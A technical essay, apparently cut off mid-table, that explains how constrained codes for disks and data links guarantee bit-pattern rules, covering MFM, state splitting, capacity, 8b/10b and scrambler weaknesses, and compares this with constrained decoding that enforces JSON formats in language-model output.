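# Guaranteeing a language model's output format by construction: what constrained coding shows

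## What constrained codes guarantee and how a language model produces text

A constrained code reversibly translates arbitrary data into sequences that all obey a fixed rule. Hard disks, optical discs and many data links depend on such codes because some bit patterns are hard to read back even from a perfect recording. Before a disk drive writes the user's bits, an encoder turns them into a longer sequence that lacks those patterns, and a decoder reverses the translation when the drive reads the data back. The encoder never produces a forbidden pattern, whatever the user stores, even if the file was designed to cause one.

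Constrained decoding is a newer technique with a similar aim. It limits what a language model can produce so that its output has the right format. Programs that use a model's output usually need an exact format, often JSON, a text notation that puts named fields between braces. One misplaced character can make these programs fail. The question is whether, and under what conditions, a model's output format can be as certain as the pattern on a disk.

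### Why disks forbid some patterns

The write head of a magnetic disk magnetises each short stretch of track in one of two directions. Under a common convention, a reversal of direction stands for a 1 and no reversal stands for a 0. When the disk is read, each reversal produces a voltage pulse, and the classic way to recover the 1s is to look for the peaks of the pulses. In their survey *Codes for Digital Recorders*, Immink, Siegel and Wolf (1998) trace two kinds of reading error to the bit pattern itself.

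If two reversals are too close together, their pulses overlap and the peaks shift. The drive also miscounts the zeros between reversals that are too far apart. A 0 produces no pulse, so the drive can only count zeros by time, using a clock that it corrects whenever a pulse arrives. A 512-byte sector of zeros would be 4,096 bits without a pulse. Over that stretch, a speed error of 0.1% puts the count off by four bits and misaligns everything after it.

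The (d,k) rule deals with both problems. It requires at least d zeros between successive 1s, which keeps the pulses apart, and at most k zeros, so that pulses arrive often enough to keep the clock synchronized. Floppy disks used d = 1 and k = 3 for many years. With these values, the string 010010001 is legal, but 011000001 breaks both limits because no zeros separate its first two 1s and five zeros separate the second 1 from the third.

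The right values depend on the reading device. From about 1990, as Immink and colleagues describe, drive makers moved from peak detection to methods that allow for overlap between neighbouring pulses and estimate the most likely bit sequence from samples of the signal. Such drives can use d = 0, but they still need a limit on long runs of zeros. The rule governs only what the encoder writes. Noise can still corrupt a legal sequence during reading, so drives wrap a separate error-correcting code around the constrained one.

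### The rule as a finite automaton

Claude Shannon described restrictions of this kind in 1948, before disk drives existed, in the paper that founded information theory. He imagined a system with a set of possible states. Each state permits only certain symbols, and each symbol sent moves the system to a new state. Computer scientists call this kind of machine a finite automaton. It has finitely many states and moves between them as it reads symbols one at a time.

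The (1,3) rule needs four states, because the only thing to remember is how many zeros have passed since the last 1.

| State | Zeros since the last 1 | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | none | s1 | not allowed |
| s1 | one | s2 | s0 |
| s2 | two | s3 | s0 |
| s3 | three | not allowed | s0 |

Reading starts in s0, as if the previous symbol had been a 1. The legal string 010010001 leads through s1, s0, s1, s2, s0, s1, s2 and s3, then back to s0. The illegal string 011000001 fails at its third symbol because s0 doesn't allow a 1. The automaton is deterministic, meaning each symbol leads from a given state to at most one next state.

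Suppose a block of data must end on a 1. Then s0 is the only accepting state, meaning the only state in which the text read so far is a complete, valid output. The string 0100 breaks no rule, but it is unfinished because it ends in s2. This hardly matters on a disk, where a (d,k) sequence can stop almost anywhere, but a program that receives half a JSON object can't use it.

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. All four states in the table are live. The paper's definition of an automaton requires every symbol to lead somewhere from every state, so the two "not allowed" cells would point to a fifth, dead state that no symbol leads out of.

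The set of strings that an automaton accepts is its language, and a language that some finite automaton accepts is a regular language. The language in the example contains every block built from the pieces 01, 001 and 0001 in any order. Programmers write it as the regular expression (01|001|0001)\*, where the bar means "or" and the star means "repeated any number of times, including none". Koo, Liu and He (2024) recall two textbook results that make this notation useful in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*. Regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same languages, and any automaton with several possible moves for one symbol has an equivalent deterministic automaton.

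### How a language model produces text

A language model builds text from tokens, fixed strings that are often several characters long. Its vocabulary is the complete list of these tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) uses the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early model. Commonly used models have more than 100,000 tokens, according to Koo and colleagues. Token boundaries depend on the statistics of the training text rather than on any format, so a single token can contain the end of one field and the start of the next.

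A language model generates text in a loop. It takes the tokens so far, including the prompt, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Willard and Louf point out that their description of this process fits any function that takes a token sequence and returns a distribution over the next token. The loop doesn't depend on the network's internal workings or training, which helps support a claim meant to hold whatever the model's weights.

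Before the draw, the software usually adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The network itself puts out a score zᵢ for each token i, and at temperature T the token's probability is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Imagine a model that has just written the field name "price" and a colon, in a format that requires a number next. To keep the arithmetic small, let the vocabulary hold only three tokens.

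| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (a number, valid) | 5 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 76.6% |
| quotation mark (opens a text value, invalid) | 2 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 17.1% |
| the word "about" (invalid) | 0 | 0.005% | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Lowering the temperature shrinks the probabilities of invalid tokens but never makes them zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Some systems also set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero before sampling, but they choose those tokens by probability, without checking the format. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but it breaks the format every time on a prompt where that token is invalid.

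Small risks also add up over a long output. Suppose each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of producing a token that permanently breaks the format. The output is then valid with probability 0.999 to the power 200, about 82%.

The loop ends when the software draws a special end-of-text token or reaches the token limit, a maximum number of steps that the caller or the service sets. The model gives the end-of-text token a probability as it does any other token, so without a constraint the text can end in the middle of a field. The token limit can also stop generation in any state of the automaton, accepting or not. In the basic loop that Willard and Louf describe, the software returns the text in either case, and the text alone does not show whether the model had finished.

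### Three claims about validity

People who call a model's output format reliable may mean any of three things, and the differences are large.

The weakest is a test record, which shows that the output was valid in nearly all the cases tried. Training improves this record. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that one of the company's models, trained to understand complicated formats, matched the required format in 93% of benchmark cases, while an older model scored below 40%. Koo and colleagues stress that such tuning does not guarantee conformity, least of all in small models, and that it takes too much effort for rare or one-off formats. Although the rates have since changed, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues still describe well-formed output from advanced models as common but not assured in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026). For small open models on consumer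 hardware, *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports frequent failures such as prices written as text, missing fields and malformed JSON.

A stronger claim includes a probability and the conditions under which it holds. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual statistical bound puts its failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That is enough for many purposes, but a service that answers a million requests a day could still send out about 3,000 broken outputs without contradicting the bound. The bound also applies only to prompts that resemble the test prompts, and someone trying to break the format won't limit themselves to those.

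The strongest claim is that the output is valid for every input and every random draw. A disk encoder offers this, and a "format guarantee" for a language model ought to mean the same thing, that every output the system releases is valid whatever the prompt, the model's weights and the random draws. A single counterexample refutes such a claim and no number of successful tests can establish it, so the support has to come from how the system is built. OpenAI's announcement also reports a score of 100% on the same kind of test once the company added constrained decoding. That score alone is still only a test result, and the argument for a guarantee rests on how constrained decoding works.

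Providers make the strong claim, but with conditions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, promises output that is "always valid". OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the corresponding guide for its models, also says "always", but later warns that the response may not match if the model refuses on safety grounds or reaches the token limit. OpenAI's 2024 announcement is more exact, stating that the output will match if the model does not refuse and nothing cuts the response short. It also excluded parallel function calls, where the model requests several operations at once. Such a claim can hold for every output that meets its conditions, but developers have to handle the rest separately.

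A valid output can also be false. Willard and Louf prompted a small GPT-2 model for the year Noam Chomsky was born and allowed only answers made of 19 followed by two digits. The output was 1952, which fits the format, but the correct year is 1928.

### A short history of constrained decoding and its use in 2026

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) recounts that by 2017 researchers in machine translation were forcing chosen words and phrases into a system's output. *A General-Purpose Algorithm for Constrained Sequential Inference* (Deutsch, Upadhyay and Roth, 2019) proposed a general method in which the user supplies the constraint as an automaton and every output is a string the automaton accepts. In its parsing experiments, the system always produced a valid sentence tree, but accuracy fell slightly. On a second task, labelling who did what to whom in a sentence, the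 constraint raised the accuracy score by 1.5 points. Willard and Louf brought the approach to large language models in July 2023, using regular expressions and grammars to specify the format, and released it in the open-source library Outlines. Commercial services followed more slowly. OpenAI's earlier JSON modes usually worked but did not guarantee the format, as the developer Willison noted in *OpenAI* (2024), while open-source tools could already guarantee it for models whose weights are public. OpenAI launched its constrained version on August 6, 2024. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic opened a public beta on November 14, 2025 and made the feature generally available on February 4, 2026.

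By 2026, the technique was widely used. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to structured output, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* describes it as the basis of tool calling, in which a model's output triggers an action in another program. Developers can supply a schema that describes the required fields and their types, and *Less Is More* (2026) treats JSON output that follows such a schema as a standard feature of the major services. Anthropic's documentation lists 17 Claude models that support this feature.

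Thoughtworks' *Structured output from LLMs* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy's guide to techniques, shows how quickly practice has shifted. The consultancy rated structured output "Assess" in October 2024, "Trial" in November 2025 and "Adopt" in April 2026, and now considers it a sensible default for programs that consume model output. The rating covers constrained decoding, but also plain instructions in the prompt and libraries that check an output and retry after a failure, so a team can follow the advice and still have no format guarantee. Thoughtworks adds that all major providers now have a built-in structured output mode but support different parts of the JSON Schema language.

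## How a run-length limited encoder obeys its rule on every input

A run-length limited code is a constrained code for a (d,k) rule, so its output must obey the rule and be decodable into the original data. Wherever the rule allows several ways to continue, the encoder uses the next data bits to pick one, and the decoder recovers those bits from the choice. An encoder that instead repaired illegal patterns as they appeared, for example by flipping a bit, would obey the rule but could turn two different files into the same recording.

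### Building the MFM code

The (1,3) automaton has four states, s0 to s3, numbered by how many zeros have followed the last 1. In its graph, each state is a point, and each permitted symbol labels an arrow, or edge, to the next state. The labels along any path form a legal sequence.

A state needs two alternatives to carry one data bit, but s0 allows only a 0 and s3 allows only a 1. Taking the symbols in pairs gives more alternatives.

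| State | Legal pairs and the states they lead to |
|---|---|
| s0 | 00 to s2, 01 to s0 |
| s1 | 00 to s3, 01 to s0, 10 to s1 |
| s2 | 01 to s0, 10 to s1 |
| s3 | 10 to s1 |

Only s3 still has too few pairs. An encoder that reached it could not express the next bit, so the designer deletes s3 and the pair 00 that leads to it from s1. Every remaining state now has exactly two pairs. States s1 and s2 have the same pairs leading to the same states, so a single state can replace both.

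Marcus, Siegel and Wolf (1992), in *Finite-State Modulation Codes for Data Storage*, derive the floppy-disk code, modified frequency modulation (MFM), as follows. A data 1 becomes 01. A data 0 becomes 10 if the previous data bit was 0, and 00 if it was 1. The encoder has to store only the previous data bit.

Here is the encoding of 100110, starting in s0 as if the previous data bit had been a 1.

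| Data bit | Previous data bit | Pair written | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (assumed) | 01 | s0 |
| 0 | 1 | 00 | s2 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | s1 |
| 1 | 0 | 01 | s0 |
| 1 | 1 | 01 | s0 |
| 0 | 1 | 00 | s2 |

The disk receives 010010010100. The runs of zeros between successive 1s have lengths two, two and one, all within the limits. The run that begins with the last two zeros will also stay within the limits, because the next pair will be 10 or 01, which makes its length two or three.

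The drive decodes by taking the second symbol of each pair, so 01 00 10 01 01 00 becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the original data. Marcus and colleagues describe this property as uncommon, and most codes need a lookup table to decode. The first symbol of each pair is there only to satisfy the rule. It is a 1 between two data zeros and a 0 everywhere else.

### The definition of an encoder and the proof

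In general, an encoder takes data in blocks of p bits and writes a word of q symbols for each block. Its rate is p/q, which is 1/2 for MFM. Immink and colleagues define an encoder for a rule as a graph with three properties:

- Every state has 2ᵖ outgoing edges, one for each possible data block, and each edge carries a word of q symbols.
- The words along any path form a sequence that obeys the rule.
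- Two different paths with the same starting state and the same final state never carry the same sequence.

The encoder can't get stuck, because every state has an edge for every block. Different paths must carry different sequences, so the translation is reversible as long as the decoder knows where the path began and ended.

The simplest encoders have a single state and amount to a list of words that can follow one another in any order. A code that became standard in nine-track tape drives maps 4 data bits to 5 symbols under the (0,2) rule, which forbids three zeros in a row. Each of its 16 words has no three zeros in a row and at most one zero at either end, so at most two zeros come together where any two words meet. Under the (1,3) rule, no such list of two-symbol words has the two words needed to encode a data bit. The words 01 and 10 can each repeat, but 01 followed by 10 puts two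 1s side by side, so MFM needs a second state.

Every path must obey the rule, and there are infinitely many paths, one for each possible file. Induction lets us prove this by checking each edge. For MFM, we prove that the sequence so far is legal after any number of data bits. We also prove that it has no zeros since its last 1 if the last data bit was 1, and one or two if the last data bit was 0. Both claims hold at the start, in s0 with an assumed previous bit of 1. Suppose they hold at some later point, and consider the next data bit.

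- After a 1, a data 1 adds 01. The new run has one zero, which is legal, and the sequence ends on a 1.
- After a 1, a data 0 adds 00. Two zeros have now passed since the last 1.
- After a 0, a data 1 adds 01. The run had one or two zeros and ends with two or three, which is legal.
- After a 0, a data 0 adds 10. The run ends with one or two zeros, which is legal, and one zero follows the new 1.

In every case, the statement still holds after the new bit, so it holds for files of any length. The argument makes no assumption about which files are likely or who wrote them. Someone who knows the code completely and designs a file to defeat it can only choose among these four cases. (Scrambling, an alternative on some links, mixes the data with a fixed bit pattern and makes bad runs rare without excluding them.)

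The same proof works for any encoder built from part of the rule's own graph. It requires checking that each edge's word is legal from the state where the edge starts, and that the edge ends in one of the encoder's states. There are finitely many edges, so a program can check them all.

### Principal states and Franaszek's algorithm

The states s0, s1 and s2 form what Immink and colleagues call a set of principal states. Each state in such a set has at least 2ᵖ edges that end inside the set. The encoder can't use an edge that leaves the set, even if its word is legal, because the edge leads to a state with too few alternatives. A principal state is like a live state in constrained decoding, except that it needs a way forward for every data block, while a live state needs only one.

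A designer can look for principal states by deletion. Removing one state takes away edges that others relied on, so some of those may fail in turn, until either a set survives or nothing is left. Peter Franaszek, who developed many of the early run-length codes, found a more general procedure that gives each state a whole-number weight. Let tᵢⱼ be the number of q-symbol words that lead from state i to state j. The weights vᵢ must satisfy

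Σⱼ tᵢⱼ vⱼ ≥ 2ᵖ vᵢ

for every state i, and at least one weight must be positive. In words, the weights at the ends of a state's edges have to add up to at least 2ᵖ times the state's own weight. A list of weights like this is an approximate eigenvector. Principal states are the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Franaszek's algorithm starts by giving every state the same weight L. It then repeatedly replaces each weight by

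min(vᵢ, ⌊Σⱼ tᵢⱼ vⱼ / 2ᵖ⌋),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and stops when nothing changes. For pairs of symbols under the (1,3) rule, with one data bit per pair and L = 1, the weights begin as (1, 1, 1, 1). The state s3 has one edge, and half of one rounds down to 0, so the weights become (1, 1, 1, 0). The next round changes nothing, and the three states of weight 1 are the ones that MFM uses.

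Marcus and colleagues note that the algorithm returns the largest approximate eigenvector with no weight above L. If it returns all zeros, no approximate eigenvector exists within that limit, and the designer has to try a larger L. A state with a weight above 1 has more future choice than a single encoder state needs, so the designer can divide it into several.

### Capacity: how much data the rule leaves room for

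To work at a given rate, an encoder needs a different legal sequence for each possible input. Under the (1,3) rule, the numbers of legal sequences of lengths 1 to 12 starting from s0 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 19, 28, 41, 60 and 88. Only 88 of the 4,096 binary strings of length 12 are therefore legal, and MFM needs 64 of them to represent six data bits.

Every new run adds one of the pieces 01, 001 or 0001, so from the fifth number on, each count is the sum of the counts two, three and four places earlier (88 = 41 + 28 + 19, for instance). Sequences of numbers with this pattern grow by a nearly constant factor λ at each step, and λ must satisfy

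λ⁴ = λ² + λ + 1.

The largest real solution is about 1.4656. Its base-2 logarithm is the capacity, the number of bits of free choice per symbol in the limit of long sequences. For the (1,3) rule, the capacity is about 0.5515.

Shannon's method works for any rule with a suitable graph. It starts from a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the number of edges from state i to state j. For the (1,3) graph with single symbols, the rows are (0, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The largest real eigenvalue of this matrix is again λ. Its eigenvector, scaled so that s0 has weight 1, is about (1, 1.466, 1.148, 0.682). These weights compare how many legal continuations the states have in the long run. Over the next ten symbols there are 41 from s0, 60 from s1, 47 from s2 and 28 from s3, already close to the same proportions. Approximate eigenvectors use whole numbers in place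 of these weights.

An encoder that turns each block of p bits into q symbols cannot have a rate p/q above the capacity C. If the encoder has M states and reads t blocks from a fixed starting state, there are 2ᵖᵗ possible paths, and at least 2ᵖᵗ/M of them end in the same state. Those paths must all produce different legal sequences of length qt, but the number of such sequences grows only like 2 to the power C·qt. If p/q were larger than C, there would eventually be more of these paths than legal sequences.

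Practical codes come close to the limit. Marcus and colleagues list these combinations, and the last two columns follow from their figures.

| Rule (d,k) | Capacity | Code rate | Share of capacity used | Rate × (d+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 0.879 | 4/5 | 91% | 0.80 |
| (0,3) | 0.947 | 8/9 | 94% | 0.89 |
| (1,3) | 0.5515 | 1/2 | 91% | 1.00 |
| (1,7) | 0.679 | 2/3 | 98% | 1.33 |
| (2,7) | 0.517 | 1/2 | 97% | 1.50 |

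A rate-1/2 code need not reduce a disk's capacity, because the physical limit is the shortest workable distance between two reversals of magnetisation. Without a code, two neighbouring bits can both be reversals, so every bit needs that full distance. With d = 1, reversals are always at least two symbols apart, so the drive can make each symbol half as long. MFM therefore stores as much data per length of track as uncoded bits. A (2,7) code at rate 1/2 can store 50% more than uncoded bits at the same spacing. The last column of the table shows this comparison, which Marcus and colleagues call the density ratio. Shorter symbols require the drive to locate each pulse within a shorter interval.

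### The most efficient mix of runs

Capacity also determines what an ideal code's output would look like. Suppose a source builds a sequence by drawing the pieces 01, 001 and 0001 independently at random. The information it carries per symbol is the entropy of one draw, in bits, divided by the average length of a piece. *On the Capacity of Constrained Systems* (Böcherer, Mathar and colleagues, 2009) proves that this is greatest when each piece of length w has probability λ⁻ʷ. For the (1,3) rule, the probabilities are about 0.466 for 01, 0.318 for 001 and 0.217 for 0001. They add up to 1, apart from rounding, because λ satisfies λ⁻² + λ⁻³ + λ⁻⁴ = 1.

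The proof takes one line. For any other probabilities p(w), the standard inequality for relative entropy gives

−Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) ≤ −Σ p(w) log₂ λ⁻ʷ = C · Σ p(w) w.

The left side is the entropy of a draw, and the sum on the right is the average length. So the information per symbol is at most C, and it equals C only with the probabilities above.

| Piece | Maximum entropy | MFM with random data | Fair coin at each free choice |
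|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.466 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 001 | 0.318 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 0001 | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Bits per symbol | 0.5515 | 0.5000 | 0.5455 |

MFM uses long runs too rarely, and its successive pieces depend on one another, which lowers its information content further. The last column describes a source that tosses a fair coin whenever the rule permits both symbols. Although each toss is fair, this source favours some legal sequences over others of the same length. For example, it gives 00010001 a probability of 1/16 and 01001001 only 1/32. The maximum-entropy probabilities give every sequence of n symbols made of whole pieces the same probability, λ⁻ⁿ.

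The calculation works only if each sequence divides into pieces in just one way. Böcherer and colleagues show how it fails otherwise, using a source that draws from 0, 1 and 01 with no constraint on the resulting sequence. The formula gives about 1.27 bits per binary symbol, which is impossible because a binary symbol carries at most 1 bit. It counts the string 01 twice, once as a single piece and once as a 0 followed by a 1. The (1,3) pieces avoid this because each one ends at its only 1.

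### Splitting a state when no principal states exist

Some rates below capacity have no principal states. One example is the rate 2/3 under the (0,1) rule, which forbids two zeros in a row and has a capacity of about 0.694. A code at this rate turns 2 data bits into 3 symbols. The graph has two states, *a* (the last symbol was a 1) and *b* (the last symbol was a 0). From *a* there are five legal words of three symbols. The words 011, 101 and 111 lead back to *a*, while 010 and 110 lead to *b*. From *b* there are only three legal words. The words 101 and 111 lead to *a*, and 110 leads back to *b*.

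Encoding two data bits requires four words at every state, and *b* has fewer. Deleting *b* doesn't help, because it leaves *a* with only three. Longer blocks are one solution, but they can become unmanageable. For a (2,7) code at rate 1/2, the shortest blocks that work map 17 data bits to 34 symbols, so each state would need a table of 131,072 entries.

State splitting keeps the blocks short. With L = 2, Franaszek's algorithm gives state *a* weight 2 and state *b* weight 1. Each edge takes the weight of the state it leads to. The edges out of *a* have total weight 8, twice the required 4, so the designer divides them into two groups of weight 4. One group holds 011, 010 and 110, and the other holds 101 and 111. State *a* becomes two states, *a*₁ with the edges of the first group and *a*₂ with those of the second. Every edge that used to end in *a* becomes two edges with the same word, one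 ending in *a*₁ and one in *a*₂.

Now *a*₁ has four edges, *a*₂ has four and *b* has five. Once the designer deletes edge 110 from *b*, the edges of *b* and *a*₂ match and the two states can merge into one, called *c* here. Marcus and colleagues assign the data blocks to the edges as follows.

| Data | From *a*₁ | From *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 011, to *a*₁ | 101, to *a*₁ |
| 01 | 011, to *c* | 111, to *a*₁ |
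| 10 | 110, to *c* | 101, to *c* |
| 11 | 010, to *c* | 111, to *c* |

Starting in *a*₁, the encoder turns the data 00 10 10 11 into 011 110 101 111. Splitting can't produce an illegal sequence, because every path in the new graph matches a path in the old one with the same labels.

Decoding changes, because the decoder now has to look one word ahead. From *c*, the word 101 can mean 00 or 10, and the two cases differ only in the state that follows. The decoder can identify that state from the next word, which is 011, 110 or 010 if the state is *a*₁ and 101 or 111 if it is *c*. The last word of a recording has no successor, so the drive must write an extra word after it or supply the final state some other way. This is why the definition of an encoder compares only paths with the same final state.

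### The coding theorems

Shannon proved in 1948 that codes exist at rates as close to capacity as anyone likes, but his proof gave no practical way to build them. The finite-state coding theorem provides one. For any whole numbers p and q with p/q no greater than the capacity, there is an encoder with finitely many states that turns p data bits into q symbols at a time, and a decoder that recovers the data by looking a bounded number of words ahead. Lind and Marcus (2009) state in *Finite-State Codes* that such a code exists if and only if p/q meets this condition. The rate can therefore equal the capacity when the capacity is a ratio of whole numbers.

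The proof splits states repeatedly, and its main step is to show that a useful split is always available. If some weight is still above 1 and not every remaining state has n = 2ᵖ edges to remaining states, there is a state of maximum weight with an edge to a state of lower weight. Marcus and colleagues list its edges, beginning with that one, and keep a running total of the weights. Among the first n totals, either one is divisible by n or two leave the same remainder when divided by n. In both cases, some group of consecutive edges has a total weight divisible by n, and that group becomes one of the new states. Each split replaces a weight with two smaller positive weights that have the same sum, so the process must end, and the encoder has at most as many states as the sum of the original weights. In the (0,1) example, the running totals are 1, 2 and 4, and the third edge completes the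 group.

However, if a decoder tracks the encoder's states, one misread symbol can put it in the wrong state, and it may never recover. Marcus and colleagues give an artificial example in which the encoder turns 0000000 into aaaaaaa. If noise changes the first letter to b, the decoder outputs 1111111 and keeps making errors for as long as the a's continue.

Sliding-block decoders avoid this. They decode each word using only that word and a fixed number of words before and after it, so a misread symbol can cause errors only while it is inside that window. The decoder for the (0,1) code above uses the current word and the next one, so a single misread symbol can corrupt at most two blocks, or four data bits. The MFM decoder uses only the current pair, so a misread symbol can corrupt at most one data bit.

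In 1983 Roy Adler, Don Coppersmith and Martin Hassner proved that an encoder with a sliding-block decoder exists, at any rate up to capacity, for every rule that can be expressed as a finite list of forbidden strings. The (1,3) rule is one of these, because forbidding 11 and 0000 is enough to express it. Some rules used in recording cannot be expressed this way. For example, if the two directions of magnetisation must stay in balance along the track, whether the next symbol is legal can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. Later work extended the theorem to rules of this sort.

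### The rate-2/3 code for the (1,7) rule

For the (1,7) rule, which has a capacity of 0.679, these methods achieved a code at rate 2/3, or 98% of capacity. One design uses a short table in which 00 becomes 101, 01 becomes 100, 10 becomes 001 and 11 becomes 010. Used alone, the table can break the rule. For example, 00 00 would become 101 101, which has two 1s side by side where the words meet. Exactly four combinations of neighbouring blocks cause this problem, so the encoder looks one block ahead and replaces each of them with a special six-symbol word, such as 101 000 for 00 00.

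Immink and colleagues report that designers using state splitting independently arrived at the same five-state encoder graph. The two codes differ only in how they assign data to the edges. A later design needs four states, the minimum for this rule and rate. In both the four-state and five-state codes, one misread symbol can corrupt at most five data bits.

The four-state code also shows that the general theory can overestimate the window a decoder needs. A simple count of the splits suggests that this code's decoder might need a window of 14 words. Marcus and colleagues reduce this to 6 by carrying out independent splits in the same round, and then to 3 by carefully assigning data blocks to edges. Three words carry six data bits, but an error never reaches the sixth. The theory guarantees a bounded window, but finding the smallest one can be very hard. Deciding whether a given encoder graph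 has an assignment that lets the decoder work one word at a time is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers a table of states and words, but a drive relies on a circuit to implement it. A wrong entry or a wiring fault can produce an illegal sequence even if the proof is correct. The code's small size makes the table easier to verify. MFM has only four entries, and for a larger encoder, a program can trace each of its finitely many edges through the rule's graph.

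The induction also needs a legal starting point. Suppose a drive starts writing right after old data that ended in a 1, while the encoder's stored bit is 0. If the first new data bit is also 0, the encoder writes 10, which puts two 1s next to each other at the join. A fault that changed the stored bit from 1 to 0 in the middle of a file could also produce adjacent 1s. Single-state codes such as the tape code have no stored bit that could be wrong, but the old data before the join must still be compatible with their words.

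The guarantee covers the symbols only until they reach the disk. If the encoded sequence is 010010010100 and the drive misses the third 1, it reads 010010000100, and the four zeros in a row reveal the error. If it instead reads the final 0 as a 1, it gets 010010010101, which obeys the (1,3) rule everywhere. The run lengths then don't reveal the error, and the decoder returns 100111 instead of 100110.

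## When to use a hard rule, and when to filter and retry

Engineers do not always think a guarantee like this is worth the overhead. On fast data links they have used both constrained codes, which rule out bad patterns, and scramblers, which only make them rare. Developers who need JSON from a language model face a similar choice. They can forbid invalid tokens, or let the model write freely, check the result and try again if it is invalid.

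### Two codes for fast links

A data link usually sends 0 and 1 directly as two signal levels, and the receiver sets its clock by the changes between them. A long run of identical bits therefore causes the same problem as a long run of zeros on a disk.

The 8b/10b code, which Al Widmer and Peter Franaszek of IBM described in 1983, limits these runs for every input. It turns each 8-bit byte into a 10-bit word, which adds 25% to the length, and never produces more than five equal bits in a row. It also keeps the numbers of 0s and 1s nearly equal. Many bytes have two possible words, one with more 1s and one with more 0s, and the encoder picks whichever corrects the current imbalance. Gigabit Ethernet, SATA and USB 3.0 use this code.

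At 10 gigabits per second, a 25% overhead would have required lasers that could send 12.5 gigabits per second, which were not yet available. The 2002 Ethernet standard instead used 64b/66b, which adds a two-bit header to every 64 bits, an overhead of about 3%. The header is always 01 or 10. The other 64 bits go through a scrambler, which flips a data bit if exactly one of two particular bits it sent earlier was a 1. The result looks random, and the receiver can undo it because it has received the same earlier bits.

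64b/66b still contains a small hard rule. Thaler (2000) explained to the standards group in *RE: Maximum run length of 64/66b* that no run can be longer than 66 bits, because the scrambler leaves the headers unchanged. The worst case is a block of 64 ones between the headers 01 and 10, and the odds of a run that long are about one in 2⁶⁴. Many receivers tolerate 80 equal bits, so the headers alone keep runs within their limit. Only the balance of zeros and ones and the frequency of shorter runs depend on chance.

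A hard run limit requires less overhead than the gap between 25% and 3% suggests. The rate-8/9 code for the (0,3) rule allows at most four equal levels in a row and adds 12.5%. In theory, a limit of five could add as little as 2.5%, because its capacity is about 0.975. The rest of the 25% overhead in 8b/10b comes from balance, 12 control words and small coding tables.

### How crafted packets defeated a scrambler

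An earlier scrambler failed because its output was predictable. SONET, a standard for optical links in telephone networks, scrambles data by flipping each bit where a fixed, repeating 127-bit pattern has a 1. The pattern restarts at a known point in every frame. This worked well when a link carried a mixture of many telephone calls. In 1994 a standard called RFC 1619 specified how to send internet packets over SONET and added no scrambling of its own.

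An internet packet fills a long stretch of the link with one sender's data. If the sender fills the packet with the 127-bit pattern and the two copies line up, they cancel and the link carries only zeros. Manchester, Krishnaswamy and colleagues calculated the odds for a link of about 155 megabits per second in *PPP over SONET/SDH* (1997). A 1,500-byte packet spans about six rows of the SONET frame and has a 1 in 127 chance of lining up in each, so an attacker anywhere on the internet would need about 21 packets on average. The chance of at least one hit within 21 packets is about 64%.

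By one estimate, the longest possible run is 2,080 zeros. *Self-Synchronous Scramblers For PPP Over Sonet/SDH* (Ferguson and Cherukuri, 1997) gives 1,016, because the step that marks packet boundaries alters one byte of the pattern. Both figures are far above 80 bits, and either run is long enough for some receivers to treat the line as broken. Manchester and colleagues confirmed the weakness in laboratory tests on equipment that followed RFC 1619.

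The replacement standard, RFC 2615 (*PPP over SONET/SDH*, Malis and Simpson, 1999), added a second scrambler that combines each data bit with the bit sent 43 places earlier and starts from a random 43-bit value. To cancel it, an attacker has to guess those 43 bits and hit the right position in the frame. The chance of doing both is 1 in (2⁴³ × 127), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ per attempt, which Malis and Simpson judged reasonably secure.

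Whether such odds are good enough depends on the number of attempts. At 10 gigabits per second, an attacker can send about 37 million short packets a second. Rick Walker, one of the designers of 64b/66b, estimated in the mailing-list message *Re: 64/66 system benefits and ad-hoc agenda* that a determined attack would break this scrambler in about half a year. *64b/66b low-overhead coding proposal for serial links* (Walker and Dugan, 2000) therefore uses a longer scrambler, with 58 bits of state. Even with 57 bits, an attacker would need about 29 years to produce a run of 64 equal bits, and random traffic produces one about as often.

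Ferguson and Cherukuri also considered a hard rule. The step that marks packet boundaries can insert extra bytes anywhere, so inserting one for every eight would break up all long runs, but they thought the overhead was unacceptable. Inserting bytes only where necessary would have tied together two circuits that manufacturers wanted to keep separate. Scrambling was simpler, although they noted that it makes bad runs "improbable, rather than impossible" and stops working if the attacker can read the scrambled line. An 8b/10b encoder doesn't have this second weakness because it doesn't rely on a secret.

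### Limiting how often a pattern occurs

*Semiconstrained Systems* (Elishco, Meyerovitch and Schwartz, 2014) studies rules that limit how often a bad pattern occurs instead of forbidding it. For example, the (0,1) rule forbids the pair 00. If 00 may instead occur at a limited share of positions, the capacity is the highest entropy per symbol that a source can have within that limit. This gives the following capacities.

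| Share of positions where 00 may occur | Capacity (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.694 |
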